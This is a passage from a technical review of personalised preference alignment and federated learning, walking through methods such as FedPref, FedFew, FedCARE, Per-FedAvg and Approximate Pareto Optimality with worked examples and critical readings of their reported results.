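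Adding more raters improves the features but doesn't make up for a lack of comparisons from rater i. Park and colleagues therefore also suggest sorting raters into clusters with one reward model each. More clusters capture the raters' differences better but leave less data for each model.

So far the evidence for either approach is limited. Park and colleagues trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries from the five most active raters, using 5,373 from each. With the larger of their two language models, individual reward models and reward models for two clusters both predicted the raters' choices significantly better than a single reward model did, as long as training could also adjust the features. But few ordinary users will make thousands of comparisons. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried clustering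 on 21 raters. A single reward model predicted 52.1 per cent of choices correctly, and the reward models for two clusters predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. All three are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the researchers call their work preliminary.

These methods also require data on which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues note that raters can't be clustered if they are anonymous and make only one comparison each. Even accurate personal numbers are not preference weights, because the features are learned in training and none of them has to correspond to helpfulness or caution. A user therefore can't ask for more caution by raising a particular number.

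### When all the candidate answers are alike

A reward model cannot learn a preference that the comparisons never test. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much current models' answers vary compared with what people want. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday prompts, and had 21 language models respond to the same prompts. They placed the people and models on two scales from research on values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from concern for security to self-expression.

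In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. Chance probably exaggerates the difference between people and models, because each person's score came from at most 20 prompts while each model's score was an average over the full set. The study doesn't show that pooled ratings made the models so similar.

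The similarity matters for training because developers usually ask raters to choose among answers sampled from such models. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four sampled answers contained any that leaned traditional. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. Four standard training methods learned people's values much better from sets like these than from answers sampled separately from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

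### Scoring each objective separately

Varied answers can show that people disagree, but a user who wants to adjust a trade-off also needs a separate score for each objective. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens without separate scores, using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on the full dataset, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

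| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

With the two separate reward models, a developer can apply whatever weights a user chooses. The combined model has a fixed compromise built in, and nobody can work out the two original scores from its single output.

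Separate scoring requires a record of which objective each rater was judging, which may not exist if, for instance, raters interpreted the same instructions differently. For these cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range signals disagreement. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent. This makes the model more careful where objectives conflict, but it doesn't let users choose the balance, because they can reweight only objectives that developers have scored separately.

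## Grouping users whose models develop alike

A federated server doesn't have access to its users' preference weights, but it can track how their models change during training. Models trained with similar preference weights often change in similar ways, so the server can use those changes to decide which models to average. Hartmann and colleagues built FedPref on this idea. It gives each user their own model, which still learns from the models developing in the same direction.

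### One round of FedPref

Every client has fixed weights over the same objectives, and all the clients start in one group. A round then goes as follows:

1. Each client i trains its model on its own weighted sum for a fixed number of steps. It sends the model θᵢ to the server and keeps the weights to itself.
2. The server calculates how each client's model differs from the group's mean model at the end of the previous round, θ̄. The difference is Δθᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄.
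3. If the group's mean model has almost stopped moving, the server splits the group in two.
4. Within each group, the server measures how similar the clients' differences are and uses the results to compute a separate weighted average of the models for each client.
5. Each client receives its own average and starts the next round from there.

FedPref's clients don't all start a round from the same model, so the server needs the group mean as a common reference point.

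The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Hartmann and colleagues expected this measure to become less informative as models get larger. The server therefore keeps only the largest entries in each layer of the network, a fraction R of them, and sets the rest to zero. For a network with L layers, the similarity of clients i and j is

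sim(i, j) = (1/L) Σₗ cos(topR(Δθᵢˡ), topR(Δθⱼˡ))

where Δθᵢˡ is the part of client i's difference that belongs to layer l. The server then turns similarities into averaging weights:

aᵢⱼ = (max(sim(i, j), s) − s) / (1 − s)

new θᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼθⱼ / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here s is a minimum similarity. If s is −1, all clients in the group have some influence on each other, except those whose differences point in exactly opposite directions. If s is 0, clients whose differences are at an angle of 90 degrees or more have no influence on each other.

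### An example with three clients

Suppose three clients each have a model with one layer and four parameters. The previous group mean was zero for every parameter, and the server keeps half the entries.

| Client | Difference from the group mean | Entries the server keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 1, −1) | (4, 3, 0, 0) |
| B | (3, 4, −1, 1) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| C | (−4, 3, 1, 1) | (−4, 3, 0, 0) |

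The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 for A and B, −0.28 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. If the server compared all four entries, the similarity for A and B would fall to 0.81.

With s = −1, client A's averaging weights are 1 for itself, 0.98 for B and 0.36 for C. The server applies them to the complete models, so A's first parameter becomes (1 × 4 + 0.98 × 3 + 0.36 × (−4)) / 2.34 = 2.35. The same calculation gives 1.98 for B and −0.57 for C. Federated averaging would have given all three clients 1.0.

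The three clients now have different models, but C's first parameter has still moved most of the way from −4 towards the others. With s = 0, C would keep its −4, and A and B would each end up at about 3.5. C would learn nothing from A and B, even though all three agree on the second parameter.

The server splits the group when its mean model stops moving, so the clients cooperate first and separate later. The average of the three differences is the change in the group's mean model. In the table it is (1, 3.33, 0.33, 0.33), which has a length of about 3.5, so the group is still making progress together. Suppose that in a later round the differences are (2, 0, 0, 0) for A and B and (−4, 0, 0, 0) for C. These cancel out, so the mean no longer moves. The server then splits the group with spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing items by their pairwise similarities. A and B stay together,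 and C continues alone. The mean also stops moving when every client has finished learning, but a split does little harm then.

FedPref takes the idea of splitting clients into groups from clustered federated learning (CFL), which Felix Sattler, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek introduced in 2019. In CFL, clients train one shared model until it stops improving. The server then permanently splits them into groups, each of which continues with its own shared model. Two users in the same CFL group therefore get the same trade-off, whereas FedPref's clients have separate models from the first round.

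### Results with widely spread weights

Hartmann and colleagues tested FedPref on five simulated control tasks. The users were also simulated, each by a learning program with weights the researchers had generated. Each run had 20 clients, or 10 on Halfcheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run and training takes a lot of computation. Deep-Sea Treasure is a submarine task with only ten optimal trade-offs. Deterministic Minecart has even fewer, and they lie far apart. Lunar Lander and a version of it with continuous controls have many good trade-offs close together.

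The researchers either spaced the weights evenly over all possible combinations, drew them uniformly at random, or drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which made them most similar to each other. They compared FedPref with clients that trained alone and with four other federated methods. Federated averaging and FedProx both train one shared model, but FedProx penalises clients for moving away from it. CFL trains one model per group. Many-Task Federated Learning (MaTFL) averages models according to their similarity but doesn't split the clients into groups.

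With evenly spaced weights, the average weighted scores were as follows (higher is better):

| Method | Lunar Lander | Minecart | Deep-Sea Treasure | Halfcheetah | Continuous Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 18.49 | −1.70 | 0.68 | 2,266 | 22.49 |
| Federated averaging | −55.64 | −6.77 | −17.87 | 1,952 | 28.04 |
| FedProx | −73.98 | −6.75 | −23.23 | 1,948 | 27.75 |
| CFL | −94.06 | −2.74 | −34.62 | 2,831 | 25.97 |
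| MaTFL | 11.99 | −4.03 | −6.16 | 1,644 | 19.20 |
| FedPref | 29.26 | −2.35 | 2.26 | 3,045 | 45.28 |
| FedPref with a last local round | 29.47 | −2.21 | 2.78 | 3,168 | 36.52 |

On Lunar Lander, sharing a model was much worse than training alone, and FedPref was the only federated method that beat training alone. The same was true on Deep-Sea Treasure, where FedPref's 20 clients found an average of 8.0 of the ten optimal trade-offs, while federated averaging and FedProx found one and CFL found 1.2. But clients that trained alone found 7.4, so most of this variety came from giving clients separate models, and FedPref's selective averaging added only a little.

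CFL did badly partly because it rarely separated the clients. It rarely split a group on Lunar Lander and Deep-Sea Treasure, and on other tasks it often split off a single client and left the rest together. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that these lopsided splits hurt performance during tuning, which led to a threshold that mostly prevented splitting. CFL did much better on Minecart, where it found 3.0 trade-offs.

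### Where FedPref lost

FedPref was less dominant when users' weights were closer together. The next table compares the better of its two versions with the best competing method, counting those that also had a final local round.

| Task | Evenly spaced weights | Uniformly drawn weights | Similar weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 29.5 against 18.5 (alone) | 37.3 against 31.2 (FedProx) | 38.9 against 37.7 (CFL) |
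| Minecart | −2.21 against −1.70 (alone) | −1.90 against −2.52 (alone) | −2.53 against −2.47 (federated averaging) |
| Deep-Sea Treasure | 2.78 against 0.68 (alone) | 4.41 against −0.43 (alone) | 2.88 against 1.13 (alone) |
| Halfcheetah | 3,168 against 3,098 (CFL with local round) | 3,105 against 3,017 (FedProx with local round) | 2,923 against 2,853 (CFL with local round) |
| Continuous Lunar Lander | 45.3 against 28.0 (federated averaging) | 32.9 against 34.2 (federated averaging) | 33.2 against 33.3 (FedProx) |

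FedPref came first in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but several results are too close to show clearly which method is better. On Lunar Lander with similar weights, for example, it led CFL by 1.2 points, with standard deviations of 8.8 and 11.5. When federated averaging or FedProx beat it, the margins were also small.

The failure was clearer on Minecart with evenly spaced weights, where none of the federated methods did as well as training alone. Hartmann and colleagues think the task's sparse rewards made it hard to tell which clients belonged together. In sample runs, even clients with identical weights never developed very similar models.

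Plain averaging has an advantage when weights are similar, because every client can learn from all the others and the compromise disadvantages each of them only slightly. It still doesn't give users different trade-offs. On Minecart with similar weights, federated averaging found only one trade-off, while FedPref found 3.3. On Continuous Lunar Lander, FedProx was ahead by 0.1, but FedPref had the larger hypervolume, at 101 against 89 (in units of ten million).

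FedPref didn't always offer the best range of trade-offs either. On Minecart, CFL or training alone had the largest hypervolume for every spread of weights. Training alone was slightly ahead on Halfcheetah when weights were similar.

Hartmann and colleagues didn't calculate a rank correlation between clients' weights and their outcomes, so controllability remains largely untested despite the high weighted scores. FedPref also assumes that weights stay fixed during training. A user who changes them afterwards has to retrain the model.

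### A last round of local training

A simpler way to personalise a shared model is to let each client train it once more on its own weighted sum and keep the result. Hartmann and colleagues tried this by replacing the final averaging step with a round of local training. With uniformly drawn weights, the average scores before and after this change were:

| Task | Federated averaging | FedProx | CFL | FedPref |
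|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 30.5 → 4.3 | 31.2 → 3.2 | 31.2 → 10.1 | 37.3 → 32.2 |
| Minecart | −3.20 → −5.41 | −3.34 → −5.44 | −2.76 → −3.82 | −1.90 → −2.42 |
| Deep-Sea Treasure | −16.5 → −36.4 | −11.1 → −34.5 | −12.9 → −35.1 | 1.2 → 4.4 |
| Halfcheetah | 2,234 → 2,902 | 2,172 → 3,017 | 2,836 → 2,865 | 3,105 → 2,980 |
| Continuous Lunar Lander | 34.2 → 16.3 | 32.5 → 13.8 | 26.9 → 19.8 | 32.9 → 32.2 |

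Hartmann and colleagues write that the extra round lowered the scores of all the methods without personalised averaging, but their figures show that all three improved on Halfcheetah. They also improved there with the other two spreads of weights, and fine-tuned federated averaging came close to FedPref.

On tasks where scores fell, the researchers suggest that the shared model was a fragile compromise. It suited the group but was too far from any one client's best model for a single round to get there. On Lunar Lander, fine-tuned federated averaging scored 4.3, worse than both the original compromise and the 14.3 that clients achieved alone. This fits the idea that the clients had left the compromise without reaching anything better. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test whether more rounds would have helped.

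The outcome also depends on how good the shared model was at the start. With evenly spaced weights, the shared model on Lunar Lander was so poor that a round of local training raised its score from −55.6 to −17.0, still far below the 18.5 from training alone.

Local training made the clients' behaviour more varied, even where it lowered their scores. On Deep-Sea Treasure with uniformly drawn weights, fine-tuned federated averaging found 3.0 trade-offs instead of one, but most of the fine-tuned models served their users worse than the shared model had.

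FedPref changed less than the other methods in most cases, which Hartmann and colleagues attribute to its having already separated incompatible clients.

### Which parts of FedPref matter

FedPref splits users into groups and averages their models by similarity. Hartmann and colleagues also tested each part separately, using uniformly drawn weights. On Deep-Sea Treasure, splitting was essential. Averaging without it scored −21.8 and found 2.2 trade-offs. Splitting without personalised averaging scored 0.6 and found 6.8, rising to 1.0 and 7.2 with a final local round. The complete method with a final local round did best, scoring 4.4 and finding 7.4 trade-offs.

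On Minecart, clients using averaging without splitting found just 1.1 trade-offs, compared with 3.3 for the complete method, although the score alone (−2.08 against −1.90) made it look much better. Similarity-based averaging can therefore produce nearly the same compromise as ordinary averaging, much as client C's model moved towards the others in the example.

The complete method scored highest on only three of the five tasks. On Minecart, splitting followed by a local round reached −1.53, and on Continuous Lunar Lander, splitting alone reached 34.6, compared with 32.9 for the complete method. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Minecart clients needed to separate early, before they got stuck in a compromise.

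The minimum similarity s made a large difference. On Lunar Lander, the score was 32.2 with s = −1, 22.7 with s = 0 and 13.2 with s = 0.2, the last being about the same as training alone. Clients evidently benefited from being grouped with others whose models were fairly dissimilar. A low value of s worked well on most tasks, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend −1 as a default.

The evidence for comparing only the largest entries is weaker. The best of four settings beat a comparison of all entries on every task, but usually only slightly. On Lunar Lander, the scores were 33.2 and 30.8, with standard deviations of about 11. The best fraction of entries to compare varied from 0.2 to 0.8 between tasks. The best of four settings will also often come out ahead by chance.

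To check whether the server found the right groups, the researchers gave several clients identical weights. In one Lunar Lander run, 20 clients shared four sets of weights, with five clients per set. The server had separated all four sets correctly by round 16 of 28. When the sets had 2, 3, 6 and 9 members, the server never separated two of them from each other. Their weights may have been compatible, or a large set may hide a conflict with a small one. On Halfcheetah, the server sometimes put clients with identical weights into different groups. Similar development is only an approximate sign of similar weights, because clients can also diverge through chance differences in early training.

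### A few models for many clients

FedPref maintains a separate model for every client. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, propose keeping only K shared models for M clients, where K is much smaller than M. Each client tries all K models on its own data and uses the one with the lowest loss. Their algorithm, FedFew, trains the models to minimise

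maxᵢ λᵢ (minₖ Lᵢ(θₖ) − zᵢ)

where Lᵢ(θₖ) is client i's loss with model k. The inner minimum picks the best model for each client, and the outer maximum directs training towards the client that is served worst. The number zᵢ is the lowest loss the client could hope for.

A maximum or minimum can jump abruptly from one client or model to another, so FedFew uses smooth approximations. In each round, every client trains all K models and sends the updates and losses to the server. When the server improves model k, it gives client i's update a share proportional to exp(−Lᵢ(θₖ)/μ), and gives more influence overall to clients that no model serves well. For example, if a client has losses of 0.2 and 0.4 on two models, the server splits that client's influence between them 88 to 12 when μ = 0.1, and 98 to 2 when μ = 0.05. This lets the models specialise without the server assigning clients to fixed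 groups.

Guo and colleagues use "client preference weights" λᵢ, all set to 1, to control how much each client counts in training. These differ from a user's preference weights because each client has a single loss, so no user states a trade-off between objectives. The clients differ in their data.

FedFew could follow users' stated weights if each client's loss were its own weighted sum. A user who changed their weights could then test the K models again and switch without retraining, but would have only K trade-offs to choose from. The simplified training goal would need changing, however, because Guo and colleagues also set every zᵢ to 0. In the earlier example with losses x² and (x − 1)², the three users' best values of x are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A single model at 0.5 gives each of them a loss of 0.25, and the middle user can't do any better. The largest loss therefore stays at 0.25 however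 many models there are, so adding a second one doesn't improve the exact training goal. If zᵢ is instead each user's lowest achievable loss, the goal is to minimise the largest excess over that loss. Two models, at 0.3 and 0.9, then cut this excess from 0.16 to 0.04.

Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the clients' average excess loss. The limit has two parts:

((M − K)/M) Δ + a term proportional to √(Kd/n)

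Here Δ is the most that any client could lose by using another client's best model, d measures the models' complexity and n is the average number of examples per client. The first part shrinks as K grows, while the second grows because there are more models to learn from the same data. With 3 models and 20 clients, the first part is still 85 per cent of Δ, so the theorem guarantees little for the small values of K that make the method attractive. The theorem also applies to models that minimise the clients' total loss, whereas FedFew minimises the largest loss.

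FedFew performed better in tests than this limit would suggest. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it used three models for 20 clients with different mixes of categories and classified 53.7 per cent of images correctly. The best competing method reached 46.7 per cent and federated averaging 31.1 per cent.

But the improvement didn't always come from having several models. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten categories, FedFew did best with a single model, which reached 91.3 per cent accuracy compared with about 61 per cent for federated averaging, so most of that gain must have come from other differences in training. One model also had the highest average accuracy on a set of news articles, with 96.4 per cent compared with 96.0 for three. Three models did best on images of the digestive tract, with 92.9 per cent compared with 91.6 for one. Guo and colleagues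 point out that more models take longer to train and help most when clients' data differ strongly.

### A shared base for hospitals with different goals

*FedCARE* (Tripathy, Bera and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that want to predict different things. One may want to identify patients at risk of dying, while another may want to predict how long patients will stay so that it can plan its beds. The hospitals also record different information about their patients. FedPref assumes that all clients have the same objectives and differ only in how they weight them, but FedCARE lets each hospital have its own objectives.

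The hospitals first train a shared base model on the information they all record. As in Yang and colleagues' method, they send the server one update per objective, and the server combines the updates with MGDA. Each hospital then trains the model further on its own, adding its private information and using only its own objectives. If it has several objectives, it balances them with MGDA too.

Because MGDA takes no weights from users, a hospital can choose its objectives but can't say how much each one matters. Suppose two hospitals both care about x² and (x − 1)², one mainly about the first and the other mainly about the second. If the first stage ends at x = 0.5, the two gradients cancel, so the second stage leaves both hospitals there. A hospital that cared only about x² would move to 0. In a real system, the private information could change the predictions, but the method still couldn't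 use the hospitals' weights.

Tripathy and colleagues tested FedCARE on two collections of real patient records, which they divided among simulated hospitals. Each hospital appears to have had only one prediction task, so the experiments don't show how well the second stage balances several objectives. They measured accuracy on yes-or-no predictions as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, where 0.5 is chance.

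| Records | Measure | Federated averaging | Best competing method | FedCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Risk ranking | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.847 |
| Intensive care | Error in length of stay (days) | 2.10 | 1.78 | 1.47 |
| Diabetes | Risk ranking | 0.695 | 0.765 | 0.782 |
| Diabetes | Error in length of stay (days) | 2.91 | 2.25 | 1.98 |

The private information seems to account for much of the second stage's benefit. When a tenth of the intensive-care information was private, the shared base scored 0.841 on risk ranking and the complete method scored 0.846. When half was private, the shared base fell to 0.794, while the complete method still scored 0.843. The shared base had no access to the private information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of training on a hospital's own objective.

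## A shared starting point adapted with a few examples

FedCARE's hospitals train their shared base to predict well, but the model that is best on average isn't always the best starting point. Meta-learning instead trains a shared model so that it becomes good for each user after a few steps of training on that user's data.

### Training a model to be adapted

The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, applied it to federated learning. Where federated averaging minimises the average of the users' losses Fᵢ(θ), their method, Per-FedAvg, minimises

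(1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θ − α∇Fᵢ(θ))

The expression in brackets is the model user i would have after one step of size α on their own loss, so the shared model θ counts as good if it leads to good personal models.

In the earlier example with losses x² and (x − 1)², three users have their best points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If they all start at 0.5 and take one step with α = 0.25, each gets halfway to their own best point, and the largest excess loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04. The ordinary average is still the best starting point here, because both losses have the same curvature. With the steeper second loss, 4(x − 1)², the two goals lead to different models. For a step with α = 0.1, the results are:

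| Shared starting point | Average excess loss before the step | Average excess loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, best on average | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| 0.61, best after one step | 0.232 | 0.040 |

The model adapts quickly to users who care mainly about the steep loss, because their gradients are large. The starting point can therefore be further from the models that suit them and closer to those that suit users for whom adaptation is slow.

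The rounds are the same as in federated averaging, except that each local step has two parts. The client first takes a trial step on a small batch of its data. It then uses a second batch to work out how to change the original model so that the trial step would have produced a better model, and makes that change.

Computing the second part exactly requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes and take a lot of computation. Fallah and colleagues tested one version that ignores second derivatives and another that estimates their effect from differences between gradients. They used 50 clients with different mixes of images and gave every method, including federated averaging, one local step before the final test.

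On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten local steps per round, federated averaging reached 40.5 per cent accuracy, the version that ignores second derivatives 47.0 and the more exact version 50.4. With four local steps and a larger adaptation step, the figures were 36.0, 25.3 and 46.3 respectively, so in the second case ignoring second derivatives produced a worse starting point than plain averaging. The researchers took the final local step on test data, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

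### A better average can be a worse start

Federated averaging already does some meta-learning. *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (Jiang, Konečný and colleagues, 2019) points out that when clients hold equal amounts of data, federated averaging is the same algorithm as Reptile, a simple meta-learning method. In Reptile, clients take several local steps and the server moves the shared model towards their updated models. With one local step, the server only moves the model to reduce the average loss. Each further step adds a gradient that the client computes after it has begun to adapt the model.

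Jiang and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters from 3,400 people, keeping 900 of them out of training to see how well the model adapted to new users. They fine-tuned a model trained by federated averaging, using either one or ten local steps per round. With one step, the model classified 83.2 per cent of the new users' characters correctly before adaptation and 87.6 per cent afterwards. With ten, its accuracy was lower before adaptation, at 81.2 per cent, but higher afterwards, at 88.6 per cent. A developer who chose between the two models by their average accuracy before adaptation would therefore have chosen the less accurate one for users who adapt it.

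Adaptation also made the model worse for some users, and Jiang and colleagues suggest finding ways to identify these users and give them the shared model instead. Adaptation can also fail more widely. A final round of local training lowered scores on most of Hartmann and colleagues' control tasks.

### From different data to different weights

The clients in these image experiments differed in their data. *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the same idea to tasks that differ in their preference weights. In each cycle, the method draws several sets of weights at random and makes a copy of the shared policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions) for each set. It briefly trains each copy on its own weighted sum of the objectives, then uses the results to update the shared policy. A new user's weights then define another task of the kind the policy has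 been trained to adapt to.

More recent work uses meta-learning to adapt language models to people's preferences. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), each user's reward is a weighted combination of shared reward functions, much like Park and colleagues' personal reward models. Training optimises the starting weights so that they can be adjusted to a new user with a few comparisons, and it tests the adjusted weights on other comparisons from the same user. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a task, so that a model can adapt to languages with little preference data. Neither method starts from weights that a user has stated.

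### Approximate Pareto Optimality

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, October 2026) introduces Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), which combines a meta-learned starting point with stated weights. APO personalises an aligner, a small language model that rewrites another model's responses. The aligner receives the question, the original response and an instruction listing the user's weights. Training then adjusts the aligner itself to those weights. Each objective has its own loss, which is low when the aligner favours the responses that people preferred on that objective.

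APO aims for equal weighted losses: w₁l₁ = w₂l₂ = … = wₘlₘ, where wⱼ is the user's weight on objective j and lⱼ is the loss. FedCMOO-Pref has the same kind of target, which generally differs from the minimum of the weighted sum. To measure how far a model is from balance, APO calculates each objective's share of the total, pⱼ = wⱼlⱼ / Σₖ wₖlₖ, and then

β = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(m pⱼ)

Suppose a user weights two objectives at 0.8 and 0.2, and both losses are 0.5. The weighted losses are 0.4 and 0.1, which are shares of 0.8 and 0.2 of the total, so β = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.8, both weighted losses are 0.16 and β is zero. β is also zero if the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, which are better on both objectives, so APO has to reduce the losses as well as balance them.

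### Grouping by the objective that lags

If the server averaged updates from clients that need opposite corrections, the updates would cancel out. APO therefore groups clients before training, using the untrained aligner's losses on each client's own data.

It first sorts each client's objectives from the largest weighted loss to the smallest and groups clients with the same order. The objective with the largest weighted loss is the bottleneck, the one that lags most by that user's standard, and it may not be the one with the most weight. For example, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and losses of 0.1 and 0.9 has weighted losses of 0.08 and 0.18, so the second objective lags although the user cares less about it.

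APO then divides these groups further by comparing their clients' adjustment vectors, whose entries are

aⱼ = wⱼ (ln(m pⱼ) − β)

For the user with two losses of 0.5, the vector is (0.22, −0.22). The positive entry means that lowering the first loss would improve the balance, and the negative entry means that the second loss could rise. A standard clustering method groups clients with similar vectors until the number of groups reaches a preset limit, which was four on one dataset and eight on the other. For this grouping, clients have to disclose figures calculated directly from their weights, whereas FedPref's server uses only the clients' models.

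### An update that can make some objectives worse

Within a group, each client still has its own conflicting objectives. APO handles these with a method from *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra, 2021), which combines gradient descent with "carefully controlled ascent". The loss on some objectives can rise so that the model moves along the Pareto front towards the trade-off the user asked for.

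At each step, the client looks for a mixture of its objectives' gradients that reduces the imbalance β as quickly as possible without making the lagging objective worse. Other objectives may get worse, but no faster than they would if the client followed the balancing direction alone. Once the weighted losses are equal, the client looks for a step that improves the objectives without making any of them worse.

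The example with x² and (x − 1)² shows why the ascent matters. MGDA stops at x = 0.5 whatever weights the user chooses. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first objective has the higher weighted loss at that point. An APO step of size 0.1 moves x to about 0.456, which lowers the first loss from 0.25 to 0.21 and raises the second from 0.25 to 0.30. Further steps move x towards 1/3, where both weighted losses are 0.089.

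APO trains a starting model for each group in two phases:

1. In each of 200 rounds, eight clients take two local steps of this kind, and the server averages their updates.
2. In each of ten further rounds, eight clients copy the group's model and take three balancing steps on a small sample of their data. The server then moves the group's model towards the results, as in Reptile.

A new user joins the group whose adjustment vectors are most like their own and adapts that group's model with 20 examples. A user who later changes their weights has to repeat the adaptation, but other users' models stay the same.

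### Results with 20 examples

In a preliminary test, Yang, Yuan and Yang compared this approach with having each client train alone. They gave 15 clients 20 examples each from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Starting from a collaboratively trained model raised hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820. This shows that sharing helps when data is scarce, but not that APO is the best way to share.

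The main experiments also used Fed-ChatbotPA, which covers helpfulness and safety. The aligners were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with about three billion parameters. APO had six competitors:

- The untrained aligner saw the user's weights only in its instructions.
- Rewards-in-Context (RiC) trains a model to follow reward values in its prompt.
- Rewarded Soup mixes models trained for single objectives.
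- FSPO first trains on synthetic users and then adapts to the real one.
- DITTO learns from a user's example responses.
- Federated averaging provided a shared starting model, which clients adapted with the same 20 examples as in APO.

The next table compares APO with the best competing result on each measure, averaged over groups. The score is the user's weighted sum of rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance is the inverted generational distance.

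| Aligner and dataset | Score | Hypervolume | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.83 against 0.78 | 0.63 against 0.61 | 0.08 against 0.08 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.79 against 0.74 | 0.48 against 0.41 | 0.06 against 0.12 |
| Qwen, Fed-ChatbotPA | 0.78 against 0.76 | 0.59 against 0.56 | 0.06 against 0.08 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.67 against 0.61 | 0.36 against 0.26 | 0.05 against 0.17 |

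APO had the highest score in 23 of the 24 combinations of aligner, dataset and group. On UltraFeedback with Llama, the strongest competitor was federated averaging, at 0.74 in the table.

The size of that lead is uncertain. The group scores behind APO's 0.79 appear again in a later test, where they are labelled its "best" scores and its average is only 0.72. The paper doesn't explain what the best scores were chosen from. Across several stages of training, APO led federated averaging on UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 percentage points. It was ahead in 52 of 56 comparisons across both datasets, so the advantage looks consistent but smaller than the main table suggests. The researchers also set one of APO's learning rates separately for each group, and the tables give no standard deviations.

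It is also unclear which part of APO produced the lead. The paper says in one place that the federated averaging baseline used the same first phase as APO, which would make meta-training the main difference. Elsewhere it describes the baseline as a single, ordinary averaged model.

On Fed-ChatbotPA, the lead over federated averaging was largest for two groups whose users put more weight on helpfulness, reaching 8.4 points for one of them. The dataset contains much more feedback on helpfulness than on safety, so users who care mainly about an objective with little feedback may gain less.

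To test APO's grouping method separately, Yang, Yuan and Yang replaced it with clustering on users' raw weights and left the rest of APO unchanged. With Llama on UltraFeedback, APO's own grouping had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for raw weights. It did better in six of eight groups, by up to about 0.07. Raw weights did better in the other two, with 0.76 against 0.72 and 0.75 against 0.72. The researchers suggest that users with similar weights in those two groups happened to have similar bottlenecks too. Raw weights are simpler to use, and APO's grouping requires extra calculations for an average gain of only 0.02.

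### Whose weights were these?

The experiments used simulated clients rather than real users. The researchers created the clients by dividing the datasets at random, with 131 training clients on Fed-ChatbotPA and 95 on UltraFeedback. Each client had a set of weights, but the researchers don't explain where they came from. Because the split was random, a client's examples didn't come from one person whose choices might reflect those weights. Each training client had 50 examples, so the limit of 20 applied only to adaptation.

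A reward model called ArmoRM scored the responses, and its scores were combined according to the assigned weights. Adaptation raised the combined score, but this doesn't show whether a person with those weights would prefer the new responses.

The experiments don't directly test controllability either. Yang, Yuan and Yang kept the test clients' weights out of training, which fairly tests adaptation to new weights, but they didn't report a rank correlation between weights and outcomes. They also define hypervolume separately for each set of weights, so a larger value doesn't show that users with different weights received different trade-offs. On UltraFeedback, honesty and truthfulness probably overlap a lot, which would make it easier to do well on both.

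### What the guarantees assume

Yang, Yuan and Yang also prove limits on how far APO's models can be from each user's best result, as measured by the largest weighted loss. One theorem covers the group's shared model and another covers adaptation by a new user, but both depend on conditions the researchers assume.

For the shared model, the most important condition is that each client's update must lower the weighted losses of all the objectives that lag most or nearly most, at a rate proportional to how far the client is from its best result. The paper gives an example where this fails. It has two losses, 1 + x and 1 − x, with equal weights, so the best point is x = 0. Near that point the weighted losses are almost tied, and any step that lowers one raises the other. No update can then meet the condition, even though the problem is simple. Conflicts like this are the reason for using APO.

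The theorem can allow for such failures with a tolerance, but the tolerance becomes part of the final error bound, and the proof doesn't show that it is small. The proof also assumes that the clients' weighted losses stay close to balance during training and that their updates don't differ too much. The grouping is meant to keep the updates similar, but the paper doesn't prove that it does so throughout training. The theorem also allows only one local step per round, whereas the experiments used two in the first phase and three in the second.

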